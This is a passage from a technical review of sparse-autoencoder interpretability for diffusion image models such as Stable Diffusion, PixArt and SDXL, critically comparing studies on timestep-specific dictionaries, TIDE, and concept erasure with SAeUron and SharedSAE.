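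The unprompted run in Stable Diffusion v1.4 fits this explanation. Its features also predicted the rough layout at the first step, though less accurately than those from the prompted run. The only inputs to the unprompted run at that step are the noise and an empty prompt, so any information in its features about a particular picture's layout must come from the noise.

All three blocks allowed some prediction of the layout. Predictions from the up block were generally the most accurate and those from the mid block the least, which Tinaz and colleagues attribute to the mid block's coarser grid. They did not see any block specialise strongly in composition. Surkov and colleagues had tentatively assigned composition in SDXL Turbo to a block in the shrinking half, but they based this on the effects of steering with features, and a block can contain layout information without having determined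 the layout.

### Changing layout and style at different stages

Prediction shows only that features correlate with the finished picture, so Tinaz and colleagues also edited the features. They divided generation into an early stage (roughly the first 20 steps), a middle stage (the next 20) and a final stage (the last 10). They made all edits in the mid block, using the dictionary from the first step for the early stage, the one from the middle step for the middle stage, and the one from the final step for the final stage.

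The layout edit tries to confine an object to one quadrant of the picture. Let C be the set of all features that have the object's name among their labels, u the block's update at one position and f_c the direction of feature c. Inside the chosen quadrant, the edit is

u′ = u + β · Σ_{c in C} f_c

and everywhere else it is

u′ = u − Σ_{c in C} f_c

The style edit adds a single feature at every position, u′ = u + β · f_c, the form of steering that Surkov and colleagues used.

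In both cases, Tinaz and colleagues adjust the strength β to the size of the code at each position, because a fixed value did not work equally well for different objects and styles.

They present the layout edit as equivalent to setting the features to β inside the quadrant and to zero outside it, which is not quite right. Removing a feature with strength 5 requires subtracting 5 · f_c, but the formula subtracts f_c only once and leaves a strength of 4. Where the feature is absent, the formula produces a strength of −1, which the encoder can never assign. With β in the hundreds or thousands, the edit in practice mainly makes the features much stronger inside the quadrant.

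To count successes, they tried to place 10 kinds of object, including dogs, cars and apples, in each of the picture's four quadrants. CLIPSeg, a segmentation model, located the object, and an edit succeeded if the object's centre lay in the intended quadrant. For style, they used 1,000 prompts and three features from the middle dictionary: one for a cartoon look, one for sea and sand, and one for paintings. A style edit succeeded if it raised the picture's CLIP similarity to the feature's labels by any amount. LPIPS measured how much the style edit changed the picture.

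| Stage | Object in intended quadrant | Style edits that succeeded | Average rise in CLIP similarity | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

(The paper's text swaps the early and final success rates for style; the values here follow its detailed table.)

Random placement would put 25 per cent of objects in the intended quadrant, so the early layout edits clearly worked and the final ones did not. The middle result is slightly above chance. This may reflect cases like one published example, where the edit turned a teacup in the chosen quadrant into a book but left the original large book in place.

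The success rates for style need more caution, because an edit that changed CLIP similarity at random would succeed about half the time. The 78 per cent at the final stage is therefore less impressive than it looks. The average rise in similarity is more informative, and is about three times as large in the middle stage as in the others.

In the example images, adding a style feature in the early stage rearranged the scene without giving it the style. The high LPIPS value reflects a large change in the picture, but only the examples show that the change was in composition. In the middle stage, the same kind of edit produced a cartoon look or a sandy texture and left objects in place. In the final stage, it changed only small texture details. Tinaz and colleagues saw the same pattern when they varied the edit strength β widely for the cartoon feature, so a poor choice of β does not explain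 the differences in style.

Differences in edit strength could still explain the layout results. The edits used a β of 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. A stronger edit in the middle stage might have moved more objects, but a β of 400 already distorted the pictures, so there was probably little room to increase it. The final stage has half as many steps as the others, so an edit has less time to act.

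### How information bypasses an edit

The early layout edit needed a large β partly because it changes only the U-Net's bottleneck. The skip connections carry unedited representations of the old layout past the bottleneck, and the edit has to be strong enough to outweigh them.

This problem should grow during denoising. The input at the first step is pure noise, but by the middle of the run the partly denoised image latent already contains the objects in their places, and the skip connections carry that layout past the bottleneck. A failed edit at the middle step therefore shows only that changing the bottleneck alone can no longer move the object, and edits that also change other parts of the network might still move it.

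Tinaz and colleagues also suspect that information bypasses the edit through the unprompted run. This is less convincing given the guidance formula, which multiplies a change to the prompted prediction alone by 1 + w, or 8.5 here. They expect diffusion transformers to avoid the leakage because these models lack the U-Net's skip connections, and they expect similar concepts to emerge in them. Researchers who studied the transformer FLUX.1 describe its development over time differently, as a change from text-driven to image-driven computation.

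### Does style really form in the middle?

A test without autoencoders produced a different result for style. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) started generation with a neutral prompt, such as "a person", and switched at some step to a prompt that added a concept, such as "an old person". They then used a vision-language model to check whether the concept appeared in the picture. They tested the switch at every step for about 800 concept descriptions and five models, including Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev.

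Style, weather, season, time of day and colour became fixed early, so a later switch no longer added them. Age and gender became fixed in the middle of generation, and accessories such as glasses or hats became fixed last. In SDXL, a switch at 0.41 still added accessories half the time, on a scale from 1 at the start of generation to 0 at the end.

The two studies measure different things. A new prompt acts through the model's cross-attention in every layer, while a feature edit acts directly on one block, so an edit may still change the style after the prompt has lost its influence. The studies also judge success differently, and a slight rise in CLIP similarity is easier to achieve than a style that a judge recognises.

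The larger disagreement is about the start of generation. Sammani and colleagues found that moving the switch earlier never lowered the chance of adding a concept, including a style. A model can therefore take up a style from its first steps, even though Tinaz and colleagues could not steer style there with features from the bottleneck. The result from Tinaz and colleagues is better read as showing when these particular edits work than when the model decides on a style. In both studies, early changes disturbed the rest of the picture more.

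The boundaries between stages also vary between models. Sammani and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev fixed concepts earlier than the three older models. Timing also depended on context. A switch could add a baby to a playground later in generation than to a bus stop, where babies are less expected. Dividing generation into fixed thirds or halves is therefore only a rough guide.

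### Matching features across dictionaries

The dictionaries are trained separately, so feature 524 at the middle step is usually unrelated to feature 524 at the final step. As Yeung and colleagues point out, the reconstruction loss determines what an SAE's dictionary represents, and this loss does not encourage the dictionaries for two steps to share directions.

Tinaz and colleagues matched features afterwards by their labels. They chose the three style features at the middle step, partly by looking at example images, and matched them to the features with the most similar word vectors at the other two steps. This method works only for labeled features. It can pair features that have similar names but affect the picture differently, and it can miss a feature that keeps its direction while its labels change.

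It may also have favoured the middle stage in the style experiment, because the researchers selected the middle-stage features by hand and the others by word similarity. The cartoon feature offers the fairest comparison, since the images that activate it most look like cartoons at all three steps. Its edits succeeded in 77 per cent of cases in the early stage, 94 per cent in the middle and 85 per cent at the end. The middle stage still did best, though its lead over the final stage was smaller than average. Oddly, this feature is number 1722 in all three dictionaries, possibly because the autoencoders started from the same random weights. If so, some features might be matched across dictionaries by number rather than by name.

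The design also gives only a coarse estimate of when a feature first appears. With dictionaries at three steps, a feature that is missing at the first and present at the middle could have appeared at any of the two dozen steps between them. A finer estimate would require more dictionaries, and each one would need to be matched with all the others. Training time is a smaller obstacle. At the reported speeds, training dictionaries for all 50 steps and three blocks of the prompted run would take about 117 hours on one GPU. Later methods moved to a single dictionary for many steps, as Lei and Yao describe in their overview of the field.

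### Revelio: real photographs at different noise levels

In *Revelio* (2024, published at ICCV 2025), Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram also trained separate dictionaries for different layers and timesteps, but they studied how a diffusion model represents existing photographs. They compressed each photograph into an image latent, added the noise for a chosen timestep and ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the result with an empty prompt. They then averaged a layer's activations over all positions to get one 1,280-entry vector per photograph. The autoencoders use TopK with k = 32 and have 81,920 features.

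Because of the averaging, these features can show what a photograph contains but not where. Oxford-IIIT Pet, one of the main datasets, has only about 7,400 photographs, so there are far more features than training vectors, and some features may memorise individual pictures.

Kim and colleagues measured how specific the features are by taking the 10 photographs that most activate each feature, computing the standard deviation of their class labels, and averaging the result over 1,000 features. A low value means the photographs mostly belong to the same class. The measure treats class labels as numbers, so a feature that mixes classes 3 and 4 gets a lower value than one that mixes classes 3 and 90, although both are equally mixed. This makes the measure most useful for comparisons within one dataset.

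They also trained ordinary classifiers on the same layers. The table shows both results for pet breeds, using a layer in the enlarging half, and for the broader categories of Caltech-101, using the bottleneck.

| Timestep | Pets: label spread | Pets: classifier accuracy | Caltech-101: label spread | Caltech-101: classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.99 | 88.28% | 11.91 | 85.83% |
| 25 | 8.59 | 88.61% | 9.35 | 87.59% |
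| 100 | 8.87 | 88.29% | 8.72 | 88.28% |
| 200 | 8.94 | 86.89% | 8.17 | 88.36% |
| 500 | 9.53 | – | 16.65 | – |

By both measures, timestep 25 works best for breeds and timestep 200 for broad categories, though the differences in accuracy are small. This makes sense, because noise destroys the fine details that distinguish two breeds before it hides the difference between a ship and an elephant. At timestep 500, the features seemed to be mostly about texture and dim lighting.

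The two measures agree less well about layers. For Caltech-101 at timestep 25, the label spread is 9.35 in the bottleneck and 21.33 in the layer from the enlarging half, but the classifiers are almost equally accurate, at 87.59 and 87.72 per cent. The classifiers use the original activations before averaging, so their accuracy reflects the information in a layer but cannot confirm that the autoencoder found it. The enlarging half's features may represent something other than the category, such as a sketched style or a white background, both of which Kim and colleagues saw in their examples.

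Kim and colleagues tested only timesteps up to 500 of 1,000, the later half of denoising, so their results don't cover the early steps in which layout forms. They also used existing photographs, so a change between timesteps shows what the model can still detect through the noise, not when it would add that content during generation.

### CASL: starting from a known concept

The approaches so far learn features first and label them afterwards. *CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) starts with a list of concepts, such as smiling or blond hair, and looks for the features that correspond to them. The researchers first train an SAE on bottleneck activations of models that generate faces, dogs or churches. Then, for each concept, they train a linear map from the SAE's code to a change in the activation that makes the picture match the concept better according to CLIP. They treat the features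 with the largest weights in this map as aligned with the concept.

The published descriptions of the training data conflict. The main text describes activations from 50 timesteps between 999 and 500, while the supplement describes a single fixed timestep. Either way, He and colleagues do not compare features between steps.

To test the alignment, they strengthened the top feature for a concept and divided the change in the intended attribute by the average change in all other attributes. For smiling, this ratio was 4.47, compared with 3.36 for the best of five other editing methods. For the other four facial attributes, the lead was at most 0.13. Each attribute had 32 test images, and results varied widely between images.

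A single aligned feature also detected its concept only moderately well. A classifier using only the top feature for smiling was right 67.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It needed 16 features to reach 99.3 per cent, so smiling seems to be spread over several features. The editing results don't contradict this, because the edit uses a direction from the second training stage, which CLIP had already tuned to produce a smile, rather than the direction the SAE learned for the feature.

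## A dictionary told which step it is reading: TIDE on PixArt

TIDE uses a single dictionary for all timesteps, which removes the need to match features between dictionaries. The dictionary is conditioned on the timestep. Huang and colleagues posted the paper in March 2025 and published a revised version at the AAAI conference in 2026.

TIDE trains a separate autoencoder for each of the 28 blocks in PixArt-α, the text-to-image diffusion transformer on which it was developed. The AAAI version adds measurements of image quality, but its main text leaves out the full training loss and an analysis of how the codes change during generation, both of which appear in the first preprint.

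### Activations from noised photographs

Like Kim and colleagues in *Revelio*, Huang and colleagues collected activations from noised real images. They used 80,000 image-caption pairs from the dataset CC3M. Unlike Kim and colleagues, who used an empty prompt and averaged over image tokens, they ran the model with each image's caption and kept a separate vector for every token.

Noising real images makes any timestep available in a single run, but it leaves the training data without generation trajectories. At timestep 500, a noised photograph contains a faint copy of a finished image, while a half-generated latent contains whatever the model has produced so far. The two kinds of input should be similar because PixArt itself learned from noised images, but the dictionary could miss features that arise only in the model's own partly generated images.

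### What the scale and shift can do

Before encoding an activation x, TIDE changes it to

x_mod = x · (1 + scale(t)) + shift(t)

Here scale(t) and shift(t) are vectors with one value for each entry of x. A small network computes them from the timestep. Its starting weights come from PixArt's adaptive layer normalisation, so training starts from a reasonable estimate of how the noise level affects x.

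Inserting x_mod into the encoder shows what the conditioning changes. If D_t is the diagonal matrix with the entries 1 + scale(t), the encoder computes

W_enc x_mod + b_enc = (W_enc D_t) x + (W_enc shift(t) + b_enc)

Both the pattern that activates a feature and its activation threshold can therefore vary with the timestep. The decoder, ĥ = W_dec z, doesn't depend on t, so each feature adds the same direction at every noise level and only its strength can change.

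This limits how far conditioning can separate a picture's content from the noise level. In the small example from the first section, an offset of (−1.5, 1) turned the activation (2, 1) into (0.5, 2). A shift of (1.5, −1) would cancel the offset, and the encoder would return the old code, (0, 0, 2.2, 0). But the decoder would then reconstruct (0.5, 2) as (1.76, 1.32), a squared error of 2.05. Without the shift, the code is (0, 2, 0, 0) and the error is 0.25. Training for accurate reconstruction would favour the second code, although the content hasn't changed.

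Adding the offset back after decoding would solve this, but Huang and colleagues' formulas don't include this operation. The dictionary therefore needs some features to represent the offset. Those features may switch on at a particular denoising step because the noise level has changed, and a reader could mistake this for new content in the picture.

A fixed direction doesn't guarantee a fixed meaning either. *TA-SAE*, an ICML 2026 study of FLUX.1-dev, describes features that reconstruct activations well but change their meaning during denoising, and concepts that move from one feature to another. In a later test by Yeung and colleagues, a TIDE-style dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as their trajectory-based method but was worse at locating when a class label had changed.

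### The training loss

TIDE uses TopK to limit the number of active features. The first preprint adds up four loss terms, each with its own weight λ:

| Term | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | λ ‖x − x̂‖² | Keeps the reconstruction x̂ close to the activation |
| Cosine | λ (1 − cos(x, x̂)) | Aligns their directions, whatever their lengths |
| Temporal | λ ‖F_t − F_{t+1}‖² | Discourages changes between neighbouring timesteps |
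| Sparsity | Huber loss on S − S_target | Keeps the sparsity S near a target |

The Huber loss grows quadratically for small deviations and linearly for large ones. Another penalty discourages large weights in the encoder and decoder.

The preprint doesn't define F in the temporal term, but its editing formulas use the same letter for the code. If F means the code here too, the term could blur the timing that researchers want to measure. A feature that rises from 0 to 3 in one step gets a penalty of 9, while one that rises by 1 in each of three steps gets a total penalty of 3. Training would favour the gradual rise even if the model had added the content all at once. Huang and colleagues report no experiment without this term, so the size of the effect is unknown. *TA-SAE* tries to avoid the problem by learning how persistent each feature should be, so that short-lived features can still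 change quickly.

### Conditioning or token sampling?

Huang and colleagues introduced the conditioning mainly because an ordinary SAE learned slowly, although it reconstructed the activations fairly well. They report much faster training with TIDE but don't quantify the difference. They do compare reconstruction quality, with and without a second change, training on a random sixteenth of each image's tokens (256 of 4,096 at PixArt's full resolution). The table shows averages over the 28 blocks, with validation on 500 held-out image-caption pairs.

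| Autoencoder | Training error | Training cosine | Validation error | Validation cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.0033 | 0.968 | 0.0123 | 0.935 |
| SAE, sampled tokens | 0.0025 | 0.970 | 0.0126 | 0.962 |
| TIDE | 0.0031 | 0.970 | 0.0102 | 0.944 |
| TIDE, sampled tokens | 0.0025 | 0.972 | 0.0102 | 0.964 |

The error is the mean squared error, and the cosine measures how closely the reconstruction's direction matches the activation's. On validation data, conditioning lowers the error by 17 per cent without sampling and 19 per cent with it. Conditioning also raises the cosine from 0.935 to 0.944 without sampling, but only from 0.962 to 0.964 with it. Sampling alone raises the cosine from 0.935 to 0.962 and leaves the error almost unchanged.

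Conditioning and sampling therefore improve different things. A few very long vectors can dominate the squared error, whereas the cosine does not depend on length and weights every token equally. Conditioning may mostly help the autoencoder reconstruct the lengths, which would make sense for a method that rescales its input. Sampling mostly improves the directions, which matter more for identifying the features in a token.

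Random sampling seems to reduce repetition in training, because neighbouring tokens in a picture are often similar. Huang and colleagues suggest that it makes training focus on informative local features, which seems less likely because a random choice doesn't favour informative tokens. In all four versions the validation error is at least three times the training error, which suggests considerable overfitting to the 80,000 training images.

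Other groups have also found that timestep conditioning makes little difference to reconstruction for image activations. In a U-Net, He and colleagues saw a slight improvement. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, tested it on transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input. They found almost no benefit for FLUX.1's image tokens but a clear one for its text tokens.

### Dictionary size and sparsity

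Huang and colleagues enlarged the dictionary from 4,608 to 73,728 features and raised k. Reconstruction improved steadily, reaching an error on the order of 0.001 and a cosine similarity near 0.97. They call these results scaling laws, but they only plot the curves and give no formula for predicting a larger dictionary's error. The best values match the training columns of the table above, not the validation columns.

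Such accuracy is less impressive given how many features are active. At the standard sparsity of 5 per cent, each token activates about 3,686 of the 73,728 features. The dictionaries of Surkov and colleagues used at most 160 active features per token, and *D-Scope* (2026) used 64 of 18,432 for a one-step version of PixArt.

In *D-Scope*, PixArt's activations have 1,152 entries, the same width as the largest model in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*. A suitable set of 1,152 directions can reproduce any vector of that length exactly, so TIDE would have more than three times as many active features as it needs for a perfect copy. Huang and colleagues, however, describe the large dictionary as 16 times the size of the activation, which implies an activation of 4,608 entries. They may have used a wider layer inside each block, but even then TIDE would have 80 per cent as many active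 features as the activation has entries. A person can't read a token's content from thousands of features at once, and with so many available, an accurate reconstruction is weak evidence that any one of them is meaningful.

### Running PixArt on the reconstructions

Reconstruction quality is a poor guide to visible damage, as the SDXL Turbo dictionaries showed. Huang and colleagues therefore also replaced a block's activations with their reconstructions and measured the diffusion loss, the error in PixArt's noise prediction. With 73,728 features, they report, again as a plot, a loss comparable to the original model's and lower than with other types of SAE. The diffusion loss measures single runs of the network, but during generation a small error at one step changes the input to the next, so errors can add up.

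The AAAI version addresses this by generating whole pictures. It uses the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). It also scores how well the pictures match prompts about colours, shapes, spatial relations and other properties. The table gives the FID and two of the six prompt scores.

| Version of PixArt | FID | Colour | Complex prompts |
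|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.30 | 0.688 | 0.412 |
| With SAE | 7.93 | 0.602 | 0.352 |
| With TIDE, standard settings | 7.45 | 0.647 | 0.392 |
| With TIDE, 3% sparsity | 7.60 | 0.589 | 0.348 |
| With TIDE in block 4 | 10.49 | 0.495 | 0.141 |
| With TIDE in block 10 | 8.92 | 0.607 | 0.244 |
| With TIDE in block 27 | 7.64 | 0.672 | 0.352 |
| With SAE in block 27 | 7.34 | 0.663 | 0.382 |
| With TIDE in block 28 | 7.34 | 0.672 | 0.349 |

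TIDE raises the FID by 0.15 and the ordinary SAE raises it by 0.63, so conditioning appears to help the pictures much more than the reconstructions. Some of the gap may come from token sampling instead, because the standard TIDE settings include it and Huang and colleagues don't say whether the SAE in this comparison used it too. They write that TIDE does worse without sampling, but their table has no row for that case.

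The direct comparison in block 27 is less favourable to TIDE. The ordinary SAE has the better FID and the better score on complex prompts, while TIDE leads by 0.006 to 0.015 on the other five prompt scores. These differences are small, and there were no repeated runs to show how much they vary by chance. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* also warns that FID is sensitive to small implementation details.

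Replacing activations does much less damage in the last blocks than in the early ones. Huang and colleagues conclude that later blocks contain richer meaning and recommend block 27, although block 28 has the lower FID. A simpler explanation is that an error in block 4 passes through 24 more blocks, each of which can amplify it, while an error in block 28 goes almost directly to the output.

The same comparison on two other models, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev, gives the most consistent support for conditioning. TIDE beats the ordinary SAE on FID and all six prompt scores on both models. TIDE takes its starting weights from a transformer's normalisation layers, and Huang and colleagues don't explain how they adapted it to SDXL, which is a U-Net. All twelve prompt scores are lower than those of the original models, although they describe them as close or slightly better. On FLUX.1-dev, TIDE raises the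 FID by only 0.04 but lowers the colour score from 0.612 to 0.549. The pictures still look realistic as a group but follow their prompts less well, which suggests that the reconstructions lose some of the prompt's content.

Huang and colleagues trained for 40 hours on eight A100 GPUs, apparently for each autoencoder. That is 320 GPU-hours, compared with an hour or less for each of the much smaller dictionaries of Tinaz and colleagues. At 320 GPU-hours each, training one autoencoder for each of PixArt's 28 blocks would take almost 9,000 GPU-hours.

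### Features for classes, parts and depth

The evidence for what the features represent is a set of chosen examples. Huang and colleagues sort them into three groups. Class features include "Rococo", which has related features for houses, windows and doors, and "eagle", which has related features for birds, flying and beaks. Semantic features mark a precise part of the picture, such as the eagle's beak. Features at what they call the 3D level respond to near or distant things, or to shadows.

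To find them, TIDE started with a concept and selected 1,000 images containing it, with as little distracting background as possible. It averaged the codes from the penultimate block and looked for the image tokens most similar to this average. The highlighted regions fit the concepts well in the published pictures.

But an average code can combine thousands of features, so a good match doesn't show that any single feature represents an eagle or a beak. Averaging the original activations might pick out the same regions, but Huang and colleagues did not test this. They also don't report how many of the 73,728 features a person could name.

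The claim about depth needs more evidence than the others. In photographs, distant things tend to be higher in the frame, paler and less detailed, so a feature for any of these properties could look like a feature for "far". Comparing feature strengths with measured distances would help separate these explanations. Huang and colleagues instead cite other work that successfully adapted diffusion models to estimate depth. That work makes it likely that the models contain depth information, but not that these particular features carry it.

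### A jump when contours appear

Only the first preprint analyses generation step by step. It tracks the code during generation and compares it with a target code, using cosine similarity and squared error. Both measures change abruptly around the timestep when the picture's contours become visible. The preprint presents this as support for coarse-to-fine generation and suggests that denoising may switch between two modes at that point.

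The match between the codes and the visible picture comes from a displayed example, without a count over many prompts. It also concerns the whole code, so a large jump could mean that many new features appeared, that existing ones became stronger, or that one group replaced another. Because TIDE conditions its encoder on the timestep, the same activation can also produce different codes at different timesteps. Running the encoder on one activation with several timesteps would show how much of the jump comes from the conditioning.

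### Editing pictures with the codes

Huang and colleagues edited pictures by changing codes in the penultimate block in three ways:

- Erasing or reversing the strongest features removed the Rococo ornament from a house and left a plainer building.
- Scaling a target picture's strongest features within the original code gradually made a boy look older.
- Replacing the whole code with that of a target picture changed the shape and orientation of a building.

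After an edit, TIDE rescales the result to its original length, which keeps the change from becoming large enough to disrupt generation. The effect grows with the number of tokens edited.

Erasing features is the most relevant of the three to interpretation because it depends on which features the dictionary has separated. Replacing a whole code hardly depends on that, and copying the original activations might work just as well, as transferring whole block updates did in RIEBench. Huang and colleagues give no success rates for the examples, and they list style transfer as an application but don't measure it separately. They concede that specialised methods can produce better edits.

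TIDE did measure one kind of editing, the removal of unsafe content, on a benchmark of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, using Stable Diffusion v1.4 instead of PixArt. It reduced the share of prompts that produced unsafe images from 17.80 to 0.64 per cent, but raised the FID from 16.40 to 19.72. Concept Steerers, another method based on sparse autoencoders, did better on both measures, with 0.42 per cent and an FID of 18.59.

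## One dictionary for all steps, used to remove concepts: SAeUron and SharedSAE

A dictionary can cover every denoising step without taking the timestep as input. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on activations pooled from all the steps of Stable Diffusion. It then used the autoencoder's features to stop the model from drawing chosen objects, styles or nudity, a task called concept erasure or unlearning. Erasure is useful because image models pick up harmful and copyrighted content from their training data, and retraining them on cleaned data is expensive. It also provides a measurable test of a feature, since removing a feature that stands for cats should remove cats from the images and leave everything else unchanged.

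SharedSAE, which Lei and Yao published in October 2026, extends the idea to a single dictionary for four blocks of SDXL and all 50 denoising steps.

### Pooling the steps

Cywiński and Deja first posted SAeUron in January 2025, two months before TIDE, and presented it at ICML that year. They trained one autoencoder for objects and another for styles, each on a single cross-attention block. Both use BatchTopK with an average of 32 active features per position. With 16 × 16 positions, the average is 8,192 active features per image, but the number ranged from 5,103 to 11,276. The centre of the image received more features than most of the background.

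Because all steps share one dictionary, each feature keeps the same number throughout generation. Cywiński and Deja found that features tended to be active either mainly in the early steps or from the middle steps onwards. As with TIDE, some of this division may reflect the noise level rather than the picture's content.

To check that the features carry content, Cywiński and Deja tried to identify the object in a picture from its features at each step. They used activations from the unprompted run, which doesn't receive the object's name. A simple classifier with only two selected features per object was accurate at most steps, and with all features its accuracy rose as denoising progressed. Even randomly chosen features did much better than guessing. In a similar test for styles, accuracy began to rise only around the 30th step, and Cywiński and Deja suggest that style features emerge later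 than object features. This fits the editing results of Tinaz and colleagues better than those of Sammani and colleagues, who found that prompts fix the style early. But the style may be determined before a classifier can recognise it in one block.

### Choosing features at each timestep

To remove a concept c, one first has to find its features. Cywiński and Deja use the same score as RIEBench, but compute it separately at every timestep instead of averaging the strengths over the steps first, so the selected features can change during generation. If μ_c(i, t) is the average strength of feature i at timestep t in pictures with the concept, and μ_¬c(i, t) its average strength in pictures without it, the score is

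score(i, t) = μ_c(i, t) / Σ_j μ_c(j, t) − μ_¬c(i, t) / Σ_j μ_¬c(j, t)

Suppose a feature's average strength is 0.6 in cat pictures and 0.05 in other pictures, and the averages of all features add up to 40 in cat pictures and 50 in other pictures. The feature's score is 0.6/40 − 0.05/50 = 0.015 − 0.001 = 0.014.

Cywiński and Deja exclude dead features and those that activate unusually often, then select the highest-scoring features. Most features score close to zero. High scores are more common early in generation, while later only a few features remain strongly tied to one concept.

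For dogs, the selected features respond to parts such as ears and paws.

### Pushing features below zero

During generation, the autoencoder encodes the activation at each image position. Wherever a selected feature is stronger than its average over the whole validation set, its strength z_i changes to

z_i′ = γ · μ_c(i, t) · z_i

with a negative multiplier γ. Elsewhere the feature stays as it was, which keeps the edit close to the places where the concept appears. With γ = −1 and μ_c = 0.5, a strength of 2 becomes −1, which the encoder never assigns. The edit therefore does more than remove the feature. It also adds some of the opposite direction.

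The negative values are essential. In a test with cats, dogs and towers, Cywiński and Deja varied the multiplier and the number of selected features. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which a classifier no longer recognised the object.

| Selected features | γ = 0 | γ = −5 | γ = −10 | γ = −20 | γ = −30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 5.7 | 16.3 | 61.3 | 51.7 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 68.3 | 69.7 | 71.7 | 73.0 |
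| 15 | 6.0 | 72.3 | 75.0 | 95.3 | 78.3 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 97.0 | 78.7 |

A multiplier of zero switches the features off wherever they are stronger than average, but this removed almost nothing, even with 30 features. Possible reasons are that the weaker activations remain, that other features may carry the same content, and that the edit changes only one block, so the model can draw a cat with information from the others. Pushing against the features does eventually stop the model from drawing the object, but the earlier failure matters more for interpretation because it shows that the model does not need these features at their normal strength to draw it.

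### Results on styles and objects

The main test uses UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects. Its classifiers measure how often the target concept disappears from pictures whose prompt asks for it, and how often the model still draws the other styles and objects correctly.

SAeUron removed all 50 styles using one feature per timestep and a multiplier of −1. Objects were harder to remove, and Cywiński and Deja tuned the number of features and the multiplier for each one. The table compares the results with three methods that change the model's weights. SalUn retrains only the weights that matter most for the target, ESD fine-tunes the model to steer away from the target, and UCE calculates new cross-attention weights directly from a formula. All values except the FID are percentages.

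| Method | Style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 95.80 | 99.10 | 99.40 | 78.82 | 95.47 | 95.58 | 62.15 |
| SalUn | 86.26 | 90.39 | 95.08 | 86.91 | 96.35 | 99.59 | 61.05 |
| ESD | 98.58 | 80.97 | 93.96 | 92.15 | 55.78 | 44.23 | 65.55 |
| UCE | 98.40 | 60.22 | 47.71 | 94.31 | 39.35 | 34.67 | 182.01 |

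SAeUron has the best average of the ten methods in the full comparison, 94.03 against 92.43 for SalUn. It leads only because it does better on styles. On objects, SalUn is better on all three measures, and SAeUron fails to remove about one object in five. ESD and UCE remove more than SAeUron but badly damage everything else. SAeUron also copes well with many targets at once. With 49 of the 50 styles removed, it still drew the remaining style correctly in 96.67 per cent of pictures.

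The removal score counts a picture as a success whenever the classifier fails to recognise the target, even if the scene is empty or the object is ruined. The classifier can also name a target that is absent. Cywiński and Deja found this when they attacked their own method with UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches for prompt wordings that bring a removed concept back. Attacks on objects often succeeded according to the classifier, but the object was still missing from the example pictures. With no object to recognise, the classifier's labels were mostly arbitrary and sometimes matched the target by chance. The pictures' CLIP similarity to the object's name rose only from 0.233 before the attack to 0.240 after it.

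To remove nudity, SAeUron trained another autoencoder on Stable Diffusion v1.4, using 30,000 ordinary captions and the prompts "naked man" and "naked woman". It was tested on I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. The NudeNet detector found 743 exposed body parts in the original model's pictures and 18 after the edit. On ordinary captions the FID rose from 14.04 to 14.37, so the edit did little damage to other pictures.

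### Where removal spills over or fails

Removing dogs also degrades images of cats, and removing cats degrades images of dogs to a lesser extent. Cywiński and Deja traced this to the first 10 of 100 denoising steps, where the score selects feature 17704 for both animals. This feature is active on the heads of both animals. At later steps, the features selected for cats are absent or much weaker in images of dogs. Here, a dictionary shared between steps helps identify which feature causes the damage and when. The result also suggests that the model begins with a rough animal head and determines the species later, although a single pair of animals is weak evidence for this.

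SAeUron is much less effective at removing abstract concepts. On all of I2P, which also covers hate, harassment, violence and self-harm, it lowered the share of inappropriate pictures only from 46.9 to 44.6 per cent, while the best competing method lowered it to 26.4 per cent. For hate and harassment, the share rose slightly. Cywiński and Deja explain that their features represent visible things such as an animal's whiskers, while harassment has no typical shape or texture.

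### SharedSAE: one dictionary for four blocks

Each SAeUron dictionary covers all denoising steps but only one block. Lei and Yao trained a single dictionary of 10,240 features on the four SDXL blocks that Surkov and colleagues had studied in SDXL Turbo: down.2.1, mid.0, up.0.0 and up.0.1. As in that study, the input is the block update, which has 1,280 entries in all four blocks. The training data came from 10,000 captions and 50 denoising steps, and TopK keeps 20 features per position.

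Updates from different blocks differ in length, so a shared dictionary would mostly learn the block with the longest ones. Lei and Yao therefore divide each update x by a constant for its block, which gives x̃. A block adapter then adjusts the result:

A_b(x̃) = x̃ + U_b V_b x̃

The matrix V_b reduces the 1,280 entries to 16 numbers, and U_b expands them back to 1,280, so an adapter can change an update in only 16 directions. Each adapter has 40,960 weights, compared with about 26 million in the shared encoder and decoder.

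The encoder then computes a value for every feature and adds two terms that depend on the timestep:

u = W_enc (A_b(x̃) − β_x) + β_z + φ(t) + φ_b(t)

Here β_x and β_z are learned offsets. The term φ(t) raises or lowers each feature's value by the same amount in all blocks, and φ_b(t) adds a correction for one block, which a penalty keeps small. φ(t) and φ_b(t) only make it easier or harder for a feature to enter the top 20, whereas TIDE's scale and shift can also change the pattern that activates it. They can still affect when a feature is active. If the weakest active feature has a value of 1.5, a feature at 1.2 becomes active once φ(t) adds 0.4, even though the update is the same.

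The decoder receives neither the block nor the timestep, so each feature has one direction everywhere, apart from the block's scale.

An alignment loss encourages the blocks to use the same features. It compares the average code z̄_b of each block with that of the bottleneck block, mid.0:

L_align = ⅓ · Σ_b ‖z̄_b − z̄_mid‖²

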